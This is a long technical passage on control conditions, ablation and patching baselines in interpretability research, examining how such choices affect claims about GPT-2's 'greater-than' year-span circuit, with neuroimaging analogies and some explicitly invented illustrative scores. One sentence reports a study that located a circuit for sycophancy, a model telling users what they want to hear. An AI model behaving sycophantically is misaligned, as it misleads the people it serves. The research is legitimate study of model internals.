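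Small changes to a control can change the results considerably. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% before calibration. It rose to 69.1% with "the" as the neutral input and to 79.4% with "the man." On news topics, accuracy was 57.3% with "abc" and 65.5% with a string of random letters. A researcher could not have known from the strings alone which one to choose. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three neutral inputs. A study of the year-span task could likewise use several house-number sentences and report how much the results vary.

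A control input can also introduce a bias of its own. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, examined a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, Google's PaLM 2 favoured "yes", apparently because the two texts were identical. Using random words as the control also failed on this task.

Their alternative was to average the model's output over a batch of real inputs. This works for many classification tasks but would go wrong on the year-span task. Suppose a model has no default preference among the numbers. It compares each candidate with the start year and spreads its probability evenly over all later years. Averaged over start years from 02 to 98, its output gives 5.3% to 99 and only 0.7% to 50, because 99 is correct after every start year and 50 after only about half of them. Using this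 average as a control would make the model appear to have a strong default preference for 99, and subtracting it would remove part of the comparison that the control was supposed to isolate.

A single baseline may also miss biases that change with the prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for this, and adds that a separate baseline for every question can require too much computation. The year-span task is small enough to avoid that problem, since it has 97 start years and at most a hundred answers. The short list of answers also helps because calibration needs a finite set, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes.

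Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the per-answer ratio helps when the prompt does not list the options, but generally lowers accuracy in models that do better when the options are listed. They also point out that the ratio penalises answers that fit many questions. In the year-span task, a famous year such as 1776 could have a low ratio even when it is correct and the model gives it a high probability.

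Most of this work is meant to raise accuracy, so a researcher can check each correction against the right answers. Researchers have no right answer to check against when they estimate the share of GPT-2's score that comes from comparing. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, is closer to what researchers need to support a circuit claim. It uses calibration to test whether a known answer bias can explain a model's lopsided predictions, and keeps this test separate from the main score.

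### The assumption of pure insertion

Subtraction assumes that the task contains everything in the control plus one extra step, and that adding the step leaves the rest unchanged. Psychologists call this pure insertion. The method goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders. In 1868, he subtracted the time of a simple reaction from the time of a reaction that required choosing between responses, to estimate how long the choice took.

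Brain imaging researchers adopted the same logic, measuring blood flow instead of time. In *Arithmetic in the signing brain*, for example, people in a scanner judged whether equations such as "22 × 03 = 66" were correct. In the control condition they judged strings such as "03 = 03 = 03", which were correct if all the numbers were the same. Subtracting the control activity from the equation activity removes the effects of reading digits, making a decision and pressing a button, and should leave those of calculation. The same control would be useless in a study of comparison, because checking whether numbers match is itself a comparison.

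*The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (Friston, Price and colleagues, 1996) used evidence from object naming to argue that pure insertion does not hold in the brain. A region in the lower temporal lobe responds when people recognise objects. Name retrieval alone does not activate this region, but it strongly changed the region's response to objects. A researcher who subtracted activity during recognition from activity during naming would see extra activity there and might attribute it to name retrieval alone, when it depends on both processes together.

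GPT-2's design doesn't guarantee pure insertion either. Each layer works on the sum of earlier layers' outputs, and the MLPs transform that sum nonlinearly. Changing "asked about" to "lasted from" may add a comparison, but it may also change how strongly attention heads retrieve the 32 or how later MLPs respond to it. The difference between the two scores combines all these changes. A house-number control could lower the activity of a component that does no comparing, which would make that component look specific to the comparison.

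### When the model compares during the control

The strongest objection to subtraction is that the model may also carry out the comparison on the control prompt. Many brain imaging studies have used rest as their baseline, which raises the same problem. Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, found that the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, was substantially more active at rest than during several simple tasks. With rest as the baseline, the apparent effect of a memory task could shrink, disappear or change sign.

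A later finding suggests that the activity at rest is related to memory. *Medial temporal lobe BOLD activity at rest predicts individual differences in memory* (2008) reports that this activity predicted how well healthy young adults remembered things, whichever of two control tasks was used. *A Guide to Designing a Memory fMRI Paradigm for Pre-surgical Evaluation* addresses the problem in clinical scans by advising against baseline tasks that activate the hippocampus, the part of the medial temporal lobe that these scans aim to measure.

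There is good reason to expect the same problem in GPT-2. It tends to continue short random lists with larger numbers, and Hanna and colleagues traced that tendency to the year-span circuit. If the circuit compares numbers in year spans, it probably also compares them in random lists, so subtracting a random-list baseline would remove part of the effect.

In the invented scores, the year-span sentence raised the log-odds of a later year by 0.96 more than the house number did, which is 46% of the total rise. If the comparison also runs at half strength after the house number, the subtraction removes half of its contribution, which is actually 1.92, or 92% of the total rise. If it runs at full strength there, the subtraction gives zero even though the comparison may be responsible for nearly all of the rise. The three scores fit all these possibilities equally well.

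The difference between task and control can be larger than the effect of comparing if the task also sets off other processes, or smaller if the model also makes comparisons during the control. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on that effect.

An emptier control, such as a prompt with no number, doesn't solve the problem. It gives the model nothing to compare, but subtracting its effect leaves stepping, anchoring and durations in the result along with the comparison. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* makes a similar case against using rest as the control in brain imaging, because subtracting rest leaves lower-level processes in the result and researchers cannot tell what a resting patient is thinking about.

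### Graded controls and factorial designs

One response is to vary the need for a comparison in several steps. McKiernan, Kaufman and colleagues used a similar approach in *A Parametric Manipulation of Factors Affecting Task-induced Deactivation in Functional Neuroimaging* to study brain regions whose blood flow falls below its resting level when people start a task. They made a listening task harder in three separate ways, with two extra levels for each, and alternated every version with rest. The differences between easier and harder versions do not depend on what the brain does at rest, because the same resting state is subtracted from every version.

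Changing one word in a GPT-2 prompt can change how strongly it implies an order. "The exam asked about the year 1732 and the year 17" implies no order. Replacing "and" with "then" suggests one weakly, and "through" requires a later year. All three versions have the same length, and subtracting one version's log-odds from another's cancels any comparison that GPT-2 does equally in all three. If the log-odds of a later year rose steadily from "and" to "then" to "through", this would show that GPT-2 responds to how strongly the wording implies an order. If they were equally high for all three, the preference for later years would not depend on the wording, which would fit an automatic comparison as well as stepping.

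A factorial design varies two things independently and tests every combination. Here it would vary the wording and whether a number is present, with a string of Xs replacing any missing number. The scores are again invented, and three come from the earlier example.

| Sentence | With 1732 | With XXXX |
|---|---|---|
| "The war lasted from the year … to the year 17" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "The doctor lived at house number … in the year 17" | 0.55 | 0.05 |

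The number raises the score by 0.70 in the year-span sentence and by 0.50 in the house-number sentence. The difference, 0.20, is the interaction, which measures how much more the number raises the score when the sentence relates it to the answer. Plain subtraction gave 0.25, but 0.05 of that came from the year-span wording alone, which slightly favours later years even without a start year. In log-odds, the interaction is 0.86, compared with 0.96 for plain subtraction.

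Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, recommend factorial designs because they measure the interaction directly, whereas subtraction assumes it is zero. They combine these designs with conjunction analysis, which looks for what several pairs of task and control have in common. A second pair for GPT-2 could compare a price range with two unrelated prices. An increase in both pairs could not come only from the durations of wars.

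Interactions also depend on the scale. If the year-span sentence scored 0.49 without a number instead of 0.10, the interaction would be −0.19 on the probability scale, as if the wording weakened the effect of the number. In log-odds it would be zero, because the wording would add 0.96 with or without a number. An interaction that appears on only one scale is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 combines the number and the wording in any special way.

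A factorial design also cannot detect a comparison that runs at full strength whenever the prompt contains a number, because the number would have the same effect in both sentences and the interaction in log-odds would be zero. A zero interaction would still rule out the claim that GPT-2 compares because it has recognised that the sentence requires a later year. But stepping from any number in the prompt would also give zero, and further subtraction of scores could distinguish this stepping from a comparison only if the two distributed probability differently among the later years.

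## What changes when the reference input changes

Subtracting scores cannot separate stepping from comparing if GPT-2 also does both on the control prompt. Patching uses a different baseline, the reference input. Hanna and colleagues' reference input was the year-span sentence with its start year changed to 1701, and their findings depend partly on that choice.

### How Hanna and colleagues found the circuit

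They worked backwards from the answer, testing GPT-2's 156 heads and MLPs one at a time. For each component, they replaced only what it sent from the last position directly to the logits with what it would have sent if the start year had been 1701. If the probability difference changed clearly, the component's direct contribution depended on the start year. On 490 sentences, about five per start year, the most important components were MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9).

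An MLP only reads its own token position, so MLPs 8 to 11 had to receive the start year, 32, from other components. The researchers therefore repeated the search for these inputs, patching what each earlier component sent to MLP 11, then to MLP 10, and so on. MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so they patched both paths together. MLP 11 depended mostly on the other three MLPs, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depended on six heads in layers 5 to 8. The circuit consists of these four MLPs and seven heads.

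Patching also separated each MLP's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later MLPs. Replacing MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits lowered performance by 56%, and replacing its contribution through MLP 11 lowered it by 16%. For MLP 8, the drop was 14% for the direct contribution and 39% for the contribution through later MLPs, so it acts mainly through them.

To test the finished circuit, Hanna and colleagues let the original sentence reach the answer only along the circuit's paths and gave the 01 sentence to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the whole model, and cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%. When they swapped the two sentences, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. A larger version of the circuit, which adds early components that process the start year at its own position, had a probability difference of 71.5%.

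The two tests are good evidence that most of the information about the start year passes through the circuit, but much weaker evidence about what GPT-2 does with it. A component that adds a duration to the start year, or one that moves to the next number, would also contribute something different when the start year is 1701 than when it is 1732. Of the three alternatives to a comparison, this search can exclude only a fixed preference for late years, which would contribute the same in both cases.

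### What 01 puts in place of the original year

A score of −36.6% means that GPT-2 gave more probability to years at or below YY than to later years. If all its probability went to two-digit numbers, years at or below YY received about 68%. The probability difference would have been about zero if patching had only removed the start year and left GPT-2 giving each number the same probability, so the patched circuit was pushing GPT-2 towards wrong answers.

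In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Suppose a model must distinguish two inputs, and one component carries all the information about which one it received. Deleting that information should leave the model assigning 50% probability to each answer. Replacing the component's activation with the one from the other input makes the model assign all the probability to the wrong answer.

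Hanna and colleagues chose 01 for the year-span task because they expected it to cause large errors. Li and Janson also use 01, but as a neutral input after which every two-digit completion is equally valid. These completions are not equally likely, however, because GPT-2 favours the two decades after the start year. After 1701, most of its probability should therefore go to years that are wrong for most sentences in the test set.

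The damage from a reference depends on its year and on the rule the model follows. The table gives calculated probability differences for four simple rules, each applied as if the start year were the reference year. The scores use the original start years, which are spread evenly from 02 to 98.

| Rule | Original year | 1701 | 1750 | 1782 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
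| Step to the next number | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Add 1 to 17 years | 0.84 | −0.84 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Choose evenly among all larger numbers | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

With 1782 as the reference, the duration rule's average score does not fall, even though its answers no longer depend on the original year. A researcher who used that reference could wrongly conclude that the components carrying the start year do not matter. A reference of 1701 avoids this mistake, but the size of the fall in score still does not measure how much comparing a circuit does. The score of the rule that tests every candidate falls by 1, which is less than the fall for the rules that step or add a duration.

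None of these rules describes GPT-2 exactly, and in the real experiment the components outside the circuit still received the original year. Even so, a score well below zero suggests that the circuit rules out years before the start year and also favours those soon after it.

#### Attention to the start year

Hanna and colleagues also found that GPT-2's attention heads focus more on some start years than on others, and rather little on 01. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Patching the queries and keys with those from the 01 sentence lowered the circuit's performance by 15%, while patching the values disrupted it entirely.

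Most of the damage therefore comes from copying the wrong year, and some comes from the model reading the year less strongly. Repeating the search with several other reference years would help separate these two causes. A component that matters only when the reference is 01 may matter because the model reads that year weakly.

#### Neurons that hardly vary

The same problem affects the search inside MLP 10, where Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons separately. Most had almost no effect. Each neuron has a fixed pattern of weights over the possible answers, and its activation scales the whole pattern up or down. If *a* is the activation and *w* the neuron's weight for year *y*, patching changes that year's logit by approximately

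[*a*(01) − *a*(YY)] × *w*(*y*).

A single neuron can't produce a cutoff that moves with the start year, because its pattern keeps the same shape. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough cutoff, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

Many of these neurons contribute nearly the same amount whatever the start year. The fourth most important neuron always promotes later years. The tenth mainly lowers all answers when the start year is in the last decade or so of the century. Lowering all answers cannot by itself favour a later year over an earlier one.

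A neuron with the same activation after every start year, including 01, would have no effect when patched and would not appear on the list, so the fourth neuron's activation must vary somewhat. It may be unusual at 01, perhaps because the heads read that year so weakly. In that case, the neuron would add a general preference for late years whenever GPT-2 reads a start year clearly, and using 01 as the reference would have made that preference look like sensitivity to the particular start year. Small differences in activation between other start years could also explain the neuron's rank.

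Replacing the neuron's activation with its average over start years 02 to 98 would help show whether GPT-2 gets the year the war began from this neuron. If the probability difference hardly changed, GPT-2 would not be getting the year from it. Hanna and colleagues do not report this test.

#### A different version of the task

Changing the reference can also change which answer counts as correct. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses pairs in which only the next year is correct. After "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year", 1800 is right and 1840 is wrong. The corrupted prompt shifts the span so that 1840 becomes the natural continuation. The paper calls the task Greater-Than, but a circuit that only predicts the next number could get every answer right. A circuit that gave all later years the same probability would fail.

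### Swapping the numbers in a yes-or-no question

Bhardia and colleagues avoided the peculiarities of 01 by using the same question with its numbers swapped as the reference. For "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", the reference was "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Both prompts contain the same numbers, so a component that responds only to which numbers occur contributes equally to both. A model could not answer the question by stepping or by adding a duration.

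They patched in the opposite direction from Hanna and colleagues. They ran the model on the question whose answer is no, inserted one component's activation from the question whose answer is yes, and measured how far the answer moved towards "Yes", on a scale where 1 is a complete change. In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 scored 0.37 and 0.20, and no other head scored above 0.08.

The outputs of these two heads formed two separate groups, one for each version of the question. Adding the direction that separated the groups to a head's output, or subtracting it, shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" and often reversed the answer. Bhardia and colleagues describe this direction as a "greater than" signal.

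But the original answer was always yes and the swapped answer was always no. A head that encoded the answer to any yes-or-no question would pass all of these tests. Patching it would move the answer towards "Yes", its outputs would separate into two groups, and steering it would reverse the answer. Bhardia and colleagues tested numbers of two, four and eight digits, but they report no control using yes-or-no questions without numbers. They leave to future work whether the signal extends to comparisons of size, weight or quantity.

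A suitable control would pair "Is a rose a flower? Answer:" with "Is a rose a metal? Answer:". A researcher could record the activations of the layer-24 heads on the flower question and insert them into "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". If the answer changed to "Yes", the heads would carry a general yes-or-no signal, because the flower question contains no numbers to compare. If the answer did not change, the heads could still carry a yes-or-no signal used only for questions about numbers.

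Crossing the order of the numbers with the direction of the sign would separate the verdict from the comparison within the number questions.

| Question | Larger number | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is 1987 > 1923? | first | Yes |
| Is 1923 > 1987? | second | No |
| Is 1987 < 1923? | first | No |
| Is 1923 < 1987? | second | Yes |

A head that encodes the answer should respond the same way to the two questions whose answer is "Yes", while a head that encodes the order of the numbers should respond the same way whenever the larger number comes first, whatever the answer. Using only ">" questions can't distinguish the two, because the answer is then "Yes" exactly when the larger number comes first.

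Head 20.12, which is earlier in the network, is a better candidate for carrying the result of a comparison. Patching what it sends to the two layer-24 heads gave scores of 0.15 and 0.10, so its output must already differ between the two orders of the numbers. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the model does not encode the distinction before layer 24. That conclusion is based on a plot of the two directions in which the activations vary most, and the relevant information could lie in another direction.

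Bhardia and colleagues also found that the three other Qwen models concentrate the signal in a few heads, much as Qwen2.5-3B does. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the signal appears well before the highest-scoring head, and no small group of heads stands out. This difference between model families concerns where the signal arises, so it holds whether the signal is a comparison or a general verdict.

### What each ablation leaves in place

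With both the 01 sentence and the swapped question, the replacement activations come from another prompt. Researchers can also replace activations with zero, an average, or an optimised constant. In the year-span task, these choices have different effects on the start year and on any constant preference for late years.

| Replacement activation | Start year | Constant preference for late years |
|---|---|---|
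| Zero | removes it | removes it |
| Average over year-span sentences | replaces it with an average signal | keeps it |
| Another year-span sentence, chosen at random | replaces it with that sentence's year | keeps it |
| The 01 sentence | replaces it with 01 | keeps it if it is equally strong after 1701 |
| Optimal constant | removes it | keeps or adds whatever best imitates the model |

Zero ablation sets a component's output to an arbitrary value that the component may never produce, so later layers may respond unpredictably. It also removes signals unrelated to the start year, such as the information that the answer should be a two-digit number. Mean ablation, which uses an average instead of zero, and resample ablation, which uses a random replacement, keep information that is constant across the sentences, so they come closer to isolating the start year.

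#### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed ablating with the constant that keeps the model's output as close as possible to the original. The loss is never higher than with zero, a fixed average or random resampling, because no mixture of uninformative replacements can do better than the best single one. They attribute the extra loss from those methods to spoofing.

They measured how much ablating each component of GPT-2 changed the output on the name-choosing task that Dahiya and Blondin also used. For the median component, the change under optimal ablation was 11% of the change under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. A typical component would therefore seem about nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation.

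The ablation method also affects how good the year-span circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically selected circuit of the same size had a 42% lower loss than Hanna and colleagues' circuit. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than theirs had losses 70% to 84% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the original circuit came from a careful manual analysis and probably contains the important components. They are assuming that the manual circuit is nearly right, which is part of what the ablation should test.

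As a baseline for comparisons, optimal ablation has the same problem as Zhou and colleagues' averaging over real inputs. If a model gives equal probability to every year above YY, the best constant output by Li and Janson's measure is the model's average answer over all start years. That average scores a probability difference of 0.51 without using the start year, so the comparison itself would create an apparent preference for late years.

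Selectively erasing information can give a different result from replacing the input. When Hanna and colleagues erased the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference was still 64.7%, compared with −36.6% when they gave the circuit 01 as the start year. However, the two interventions affected different parts of the model. The MLPs may also use the start year in a form that the linear method does not remove.

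#### Miller and colleagues' tests

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such choices can change conclusions about a published circuit. They surveyed seven studies, including the year-span study, and found that no two used the same ablation procedure.

The original paper on GPT-2's name-choosing circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference between the right and wrong names when whole heads were ablated by replacing their outputs with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which better matched the circuit's definition, the median rose well above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with some reaching tens of thousands of percent, so a good average did not mean that the circuit reliably reproduced the model's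 answers.

The clearest example concerns a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, it named the right sport about 33% of the time, which is chance. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy fell to 0%. The replacements supported a wrong answer, which also explains GPT-2's −36.6%. The circuit also scored 0% in that test. This does not refute the study that found the circuit, which aimed to locate where recall occurs, not to isolate a complete circuit.

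Miller and colleagues also tested tiny transformers built from known programs, so the correct circuit is not in doubt. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three search algorithms that used resampling had seemed to fail when an earlier study judged them against the circuit required under zero ablation. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit required under resampling. Miller and colleagues concluded that "the ablation partly determines the task".

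#### Later evidence

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took the same view in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and fixed the reference input for every example. They used one search method with different ablations to find circuits, then scored each circuit by its distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. On the name task in GPT-2, circuits found with reference prompts scored 0.03, compared with 0.28 for averages and 0.29 for optimal constants. In a small Qwen model, the scores were 0.16, 0.19 and 0.15, so the advantage did not carry over. The final test also used reference prompts, which favours circuits found with them, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

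Their definition of faithfulness shows another way in which the ablation enters the result. It measures how much of the gap between a fully ablated model and the full model the circuit closes:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated model) ÷ (full model − fully ablated model).

Mueller and colleagues apply this to logit differences, but it also works for probability differences. If GPT-2 scored 0% with every component on the 01 sentence, the year-span circuit's score of 72.7% would be a faithfulness of 89%. If GPT-2 scored −84% instead, like the duration rule, the circuit's faithfulness would be 95%.

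Two studies from 2026 suggest when the choice of reference matters most. *CircuitSteer* changed only the prompts it contrasted with its target prompts. One target was a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the contrasting prompts were ordinary web text or encyclopedia articles, the method no longer found a circuit that affected the behaviour. These texts differed from the target prompts in so many ways that the features specific to sycophancy did not stand out.

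*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering protein sequences to find the circuit a protein model uses to recognise repeats. The choice of alteration affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism found. This is somewhat reassuring for the year-span task, where replacing 01 with another year would also leave the format unchanged. But the result does not help decide whether the mechanism is a comparison, because any start year gives GPT-2 a number to step from or add to.

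### Whether patching is its own control

One could argue that a patching study needs no separate control prompt. The sentences with 1732 and 1701 have the same noun, century, wording and answer format, so anything GPT-2 contributes equally to both, such as a fixed preference for late years, cancels out. They match each other more closely than a house-number sentence could match either of them. Patching also changes GPT-2's answer directly, which comparing scores does not.

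This is a good argument that a component uses the start year, and researchers still design their references with such matching in mind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the smallest change to the prompt that removes the cue to the right answer without changing the number of tokens. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) changes the answer but preserves the structure of the task. In its test of grammatical agreement, it switches both the subject and a distracting noun between singular and plural, so the two still disagree in number.

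The close match between the two inputs also limits the method. Hanna and colleagues recommend a reference from the same sort of task, so that both inputs activate the same circuit. GPT-2 presumably performs the same operation on 01 as on 32. Patching reveals which components depend on the number, but the shared operation cancels out, along with the noun and the century. A control prompt is meant to remove that operation while keeping the number.

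More precise patching would not solve this problem. Suppose a researcher replaced all of GPT-2's information about 1732 with information about 1741. GPT-2 would answer as if the sentence had contained 1741. Its answers would move up whether its rule was a comparison, a step or an added duration, and the researcher would learn no more about the rule from the shape of the new distribution than from typing 1741 into the sentence.

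Patching results only loosely constrain what a component should be called, as head 9.1 shows. Hanna and colleagues group it with the heads that carry the start year. Gould and colleagues' work on stepping suggests that it may move to the next number. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which repeats the patching on GPT-2 and a smaller model trained to imitate it, calls 9.1 a comparison head. The smaller model has none of the heads from layers 9 to 11 that the paper links to comparing and producing the answer, yet it keeps 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the task by the paper's measure. Other components might do the comparing in the smaller model, but the comparison label for 9.1 needs evidence beyond a fall in the score.

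Patching can help identify an operation when a researcher proposes an intermediate result and predicts what will happen if only that result changes. Mueller and colleagues give an example from addition. If a model computes 17 + 25 by carrying the one, replacing only that carried digit with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. A model that had memorised the sum would have no carried digit to replace. In the most successful layer, the prediction held for 66% of tests in Llama 3.1 and 46% in Gemma 2, so the carrying procedure only partly describes these models.

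The equivalent for a comparison would be an intermediate result like the one Hindupur and colleagues transplanted in Qwen. Such a test is harder with the year-span sentence because it has no second number to compare.

Hanna and colleagues' best evidence for the name "greater-than" therefore comes from another method, the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into the amount it would add to each answer's logit. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all years above YY. Stepping would raise only the next year, and adding a duration would raise only a limited band. MLP 11, however, produces a band about 50 years wide. The pattern in MLPs 9 and 10 favours a rule that covers all later years, but it does not show how GPT-2 applies the rule. Hanna and colleagues point out that the MLPs could be looking up a memorised set of later years for each start year.

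## Whether the same circuit runs on prompts without a comparison

The logit-lens pattern in MLPs 9 and 10 comes from year-span sentences, where the right answer is a later year. If GPT-2 uses the circuit because a sentence calls for a comparison, the circuit should contribute little on prompts that don't need one. Hanna and colleagues examined nine other kinds of prompt. Only the lists of random numbers don't determine whether the next number should be larger or smaller, and they report no recovery figure for those lists.

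### Recovery on other prompts

They repeated the faithfulness test on most of these prompts, again with 01 as the reference. Recovery is the share of the whole model's score that the circuit retained. It was about 89% on the year-span sentence itself.

| Prompt | Right answers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | above YY | 98.8% |
| A price range from 17YY dollars to 17… dollars | above YY | 88.9% |
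| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | above YY | 67.8%, or 90.3% with three more components |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | below YY | over 90% |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | below YY | over 90% |
| Short lists of random numbers | any | no figure, but GPT-2 uses the circuit |
| A falling list, a list in steps of two, and "17YY is smaller than 17" | varies | GPT-2 uses other components |

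The circuit does not depend on the phrase "lasted from", because it recovers more of the score on the reworded war sentence than on the sentence in which the researchers found it. It also works for prices, so it does not depend on dates either. The price figure is less certain than it looks, because an earlier version of the paper gave 96.4% and an appendix to the latest version still puts both rewordings above 90%.

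On the rising list, the original year-span circuit recovered 67.8% of the score. MLP 8 was also reading from MLP 7, which depended on two heads outside the circuit (7.11 and 6.1). Adding these three components raised recovery to 90.3%, or 82.8% in the earlier version, but the researchers chose them by studying GPT-2's behaviour on this same list. The 67.8% is therefore the result to use when judging whether the year-span circuit carries over, since the 90.3% comes from a new circuit fitted to the list.

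On the two prompts where smaller numbers are right, GPT-2 uses the circuit and gets the answer wrong. Hanna and colleagues call this inappropriate activation. Patching the circuit's components improved GPT-2's performance because it weakened the model's tendency to predict larger numbers.

Some prompts don't use the circuit, which shows that it doesn't run every time GPT-2 has to put two digits after "17". But the prompts that use it aren't simply the ones with a comparison. GPT-2 doesn't use the circuit on "17YY is smaller than 17", the only prompt that states a comparison in words, but does use it on random lists, which don't require one.

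A recovery figure for the random lists would therefore be more informative than the 98.8%, especially if measured at several list lengths, since GPT-2's preference for larger numbers disappears by a length of 20. If recovery stayed high as the preference faded, the circuit itself would be favoring larger numbers less strongly, whereas a drop in recovery would mean that other components were replacing the circuit's effect or counteracting it.

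### Two readings of the reuse

Hanna and colleagues interpret these results to mean that GPT-2's circuit does test candidates against a number in the text, but also activates on prompts where it shouldn't, including some where the opposite relation holds.

The circuit might implement a general tendency to predict increasing numbers rather than a comparison. Dates in a history, page numbers and numbered items in a list usually rise, so a model trained to predict text should learn this tendency. The circuit might produce it by stepping upward or adding a typical increment, which would also happen to give right answers on year-span sentences.

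Both readings predict larger numbers on nearly every prompt in the table, so the high recovery figures do not support one over the other. Other prompts would distinguish the two readings better.

| Prompt | Over-triggered comparison | Upward habit |
|---|---|---|
| "The doctor lived at house number 1732 in the year 17" | if the circuit runs at all, a sharp cutoff at 32 | little preference, because years do not normally continue from house numbers |
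| Random lists of growing length | a sharp cutoff at the last number for as long as the circuit runs | a preference that fades as the list looks less ordered |
| "The earlier of the years 1732 and 1755 was 17" | damage to the circuit causes errors | damage to the circuit matters little |
| "The course ran from March to" | the circuit has no special role | the circuit may favour later months |

A prompt with no start year cannot distinguish a circuit that compares years from one that continues from the start year. GPT-2 has no year to compare against or continue from, so both readings predict that the circuit will add nothing.

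Only the prediction about random lists has been partly checked. The preference fades as lists become more disordered, which fits an upward habit slightly better. This is weak evidence, because whatever triggers a comparison could also respond less as disorder increases.

Each reading also explains one result badly. If the circuit is for comparing, GPT-2 should use it on "17YY is smaller than 17". If it is for continuing upwards, GPT-2 should use it on "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where the model often answers with the next number up but relies on other components. A narrower version of the second reading could still hold if, for example, the circuit continues spans and irregular lists while a separate counting mechanism handles regular lists.

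The two readings overlap if the habit favours every number above YY equally and none below it. Judged by what it computes, such a habit would be a comparison. The remaining dispute would be whether GPT-2 makes the comparison because it has recognised that the sentence requires one.

### Heads and features that favour larger numbers

Successor heads are the clearest example of an upward preference that needs no comparison in the prompt. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if it turns more than half of the items in a test set of numbers, days, months and letters into the next item. They measured this from the weights alone, by passing the encoding of a token such as "Monday" through the first MLP and then the head, and reading off which tokens the result promoted. The token had no text around it, so the preference they found for later items over earlier ones cannot be a response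 to a prompt.

The preference is strong enough to interfere with other experiments. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gould and colleagues found a direction in the activations for each final digit of a number. Using these directions to replace the 5 in 35 with a 3, for example, should have made the head treat the number as 33 and promote a number ending in 4. They report that edits towards a lower digit often failed, and that the head tended to favour a number ten higher than intended. The final-digit directions don't contain this bias, so it must come from other information about the number, which Gould and colleagues did not identify.

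The paper also examines when this head matters in ordinary text, by replacing the head's direct contribution with its average on 128 passages from Pythia's training data. Of the cases where this head contributed more to the right next token than any other head, 43.4% involved stepping to the next item, 23.8% involved acronyms, and 18.9% were what the paper calls greater-than behaviour. A case counted as greater-than if the right token came later in an ordered series than a token the head was attending to, but not immediately after it. For example, "third" would count if the head was attending to "first", whether or not anything in the passage required a comparison.

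Head 9.1, the successor head in GPT-2's year-span circuit, cannot account for the whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues plotted the output of two other heads in the circuit, which mainly promote the start year. The MLPs must therefore do most of the work of promoting later years.

#### Goodfire's replication

Goodfire broke those MLPs into smaller parts with cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that reads the input to an MLP and learns to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. It uses many features, but only a few are active at a time, so researchers can inspect them one by one. Goodfire trained transcoders with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text, and an average of 79 were active at once. It then selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers on its single prompt with the start year 1711.

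These features do not look like parts of a single comparison. One promotes numbers above about 15 and suppresses those below. Another is active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promotes answers from 10 to about 30. A third responds only to a start year of 11 and promotes answers near 11, which Goodfire compares to a lookup. Another mostly responds to start years ending in 1 and promotes answers ending in 2, as a stepping mechanism would. The 14th most influential feature does the opposite of what the task requires, promoting small numbers when the start year is below 27.

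Many narrow rules can together perform a comparison, as they do in the neurons Hanna and colleagues studied, but the same rules could also produce only a tendency to continue rising sequences. Goodfire looked at the passages of ordinary text that most strongly activate each feature and found that the feature for numbers above 15 responds just before the largest number in a sequence, including prices, percentages and measurements. Goodfire takes this as a sign of a broad greater-than computation, but we would also expect it from a feature that predicts the next number in text where the numbers rise.

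To decide between these, Goodfire would have to check how often the feature is active before a *smaller* number. The examples that activate the feature most strongly cannot show this, and numbers in lists increase so often that many features would seem to track larger numbers. Every prompt Goodfire used included a comparison. Goodfire also notes that a feature's effect on the logits often does not match the passages that activate it.

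### How the paper's claim changed

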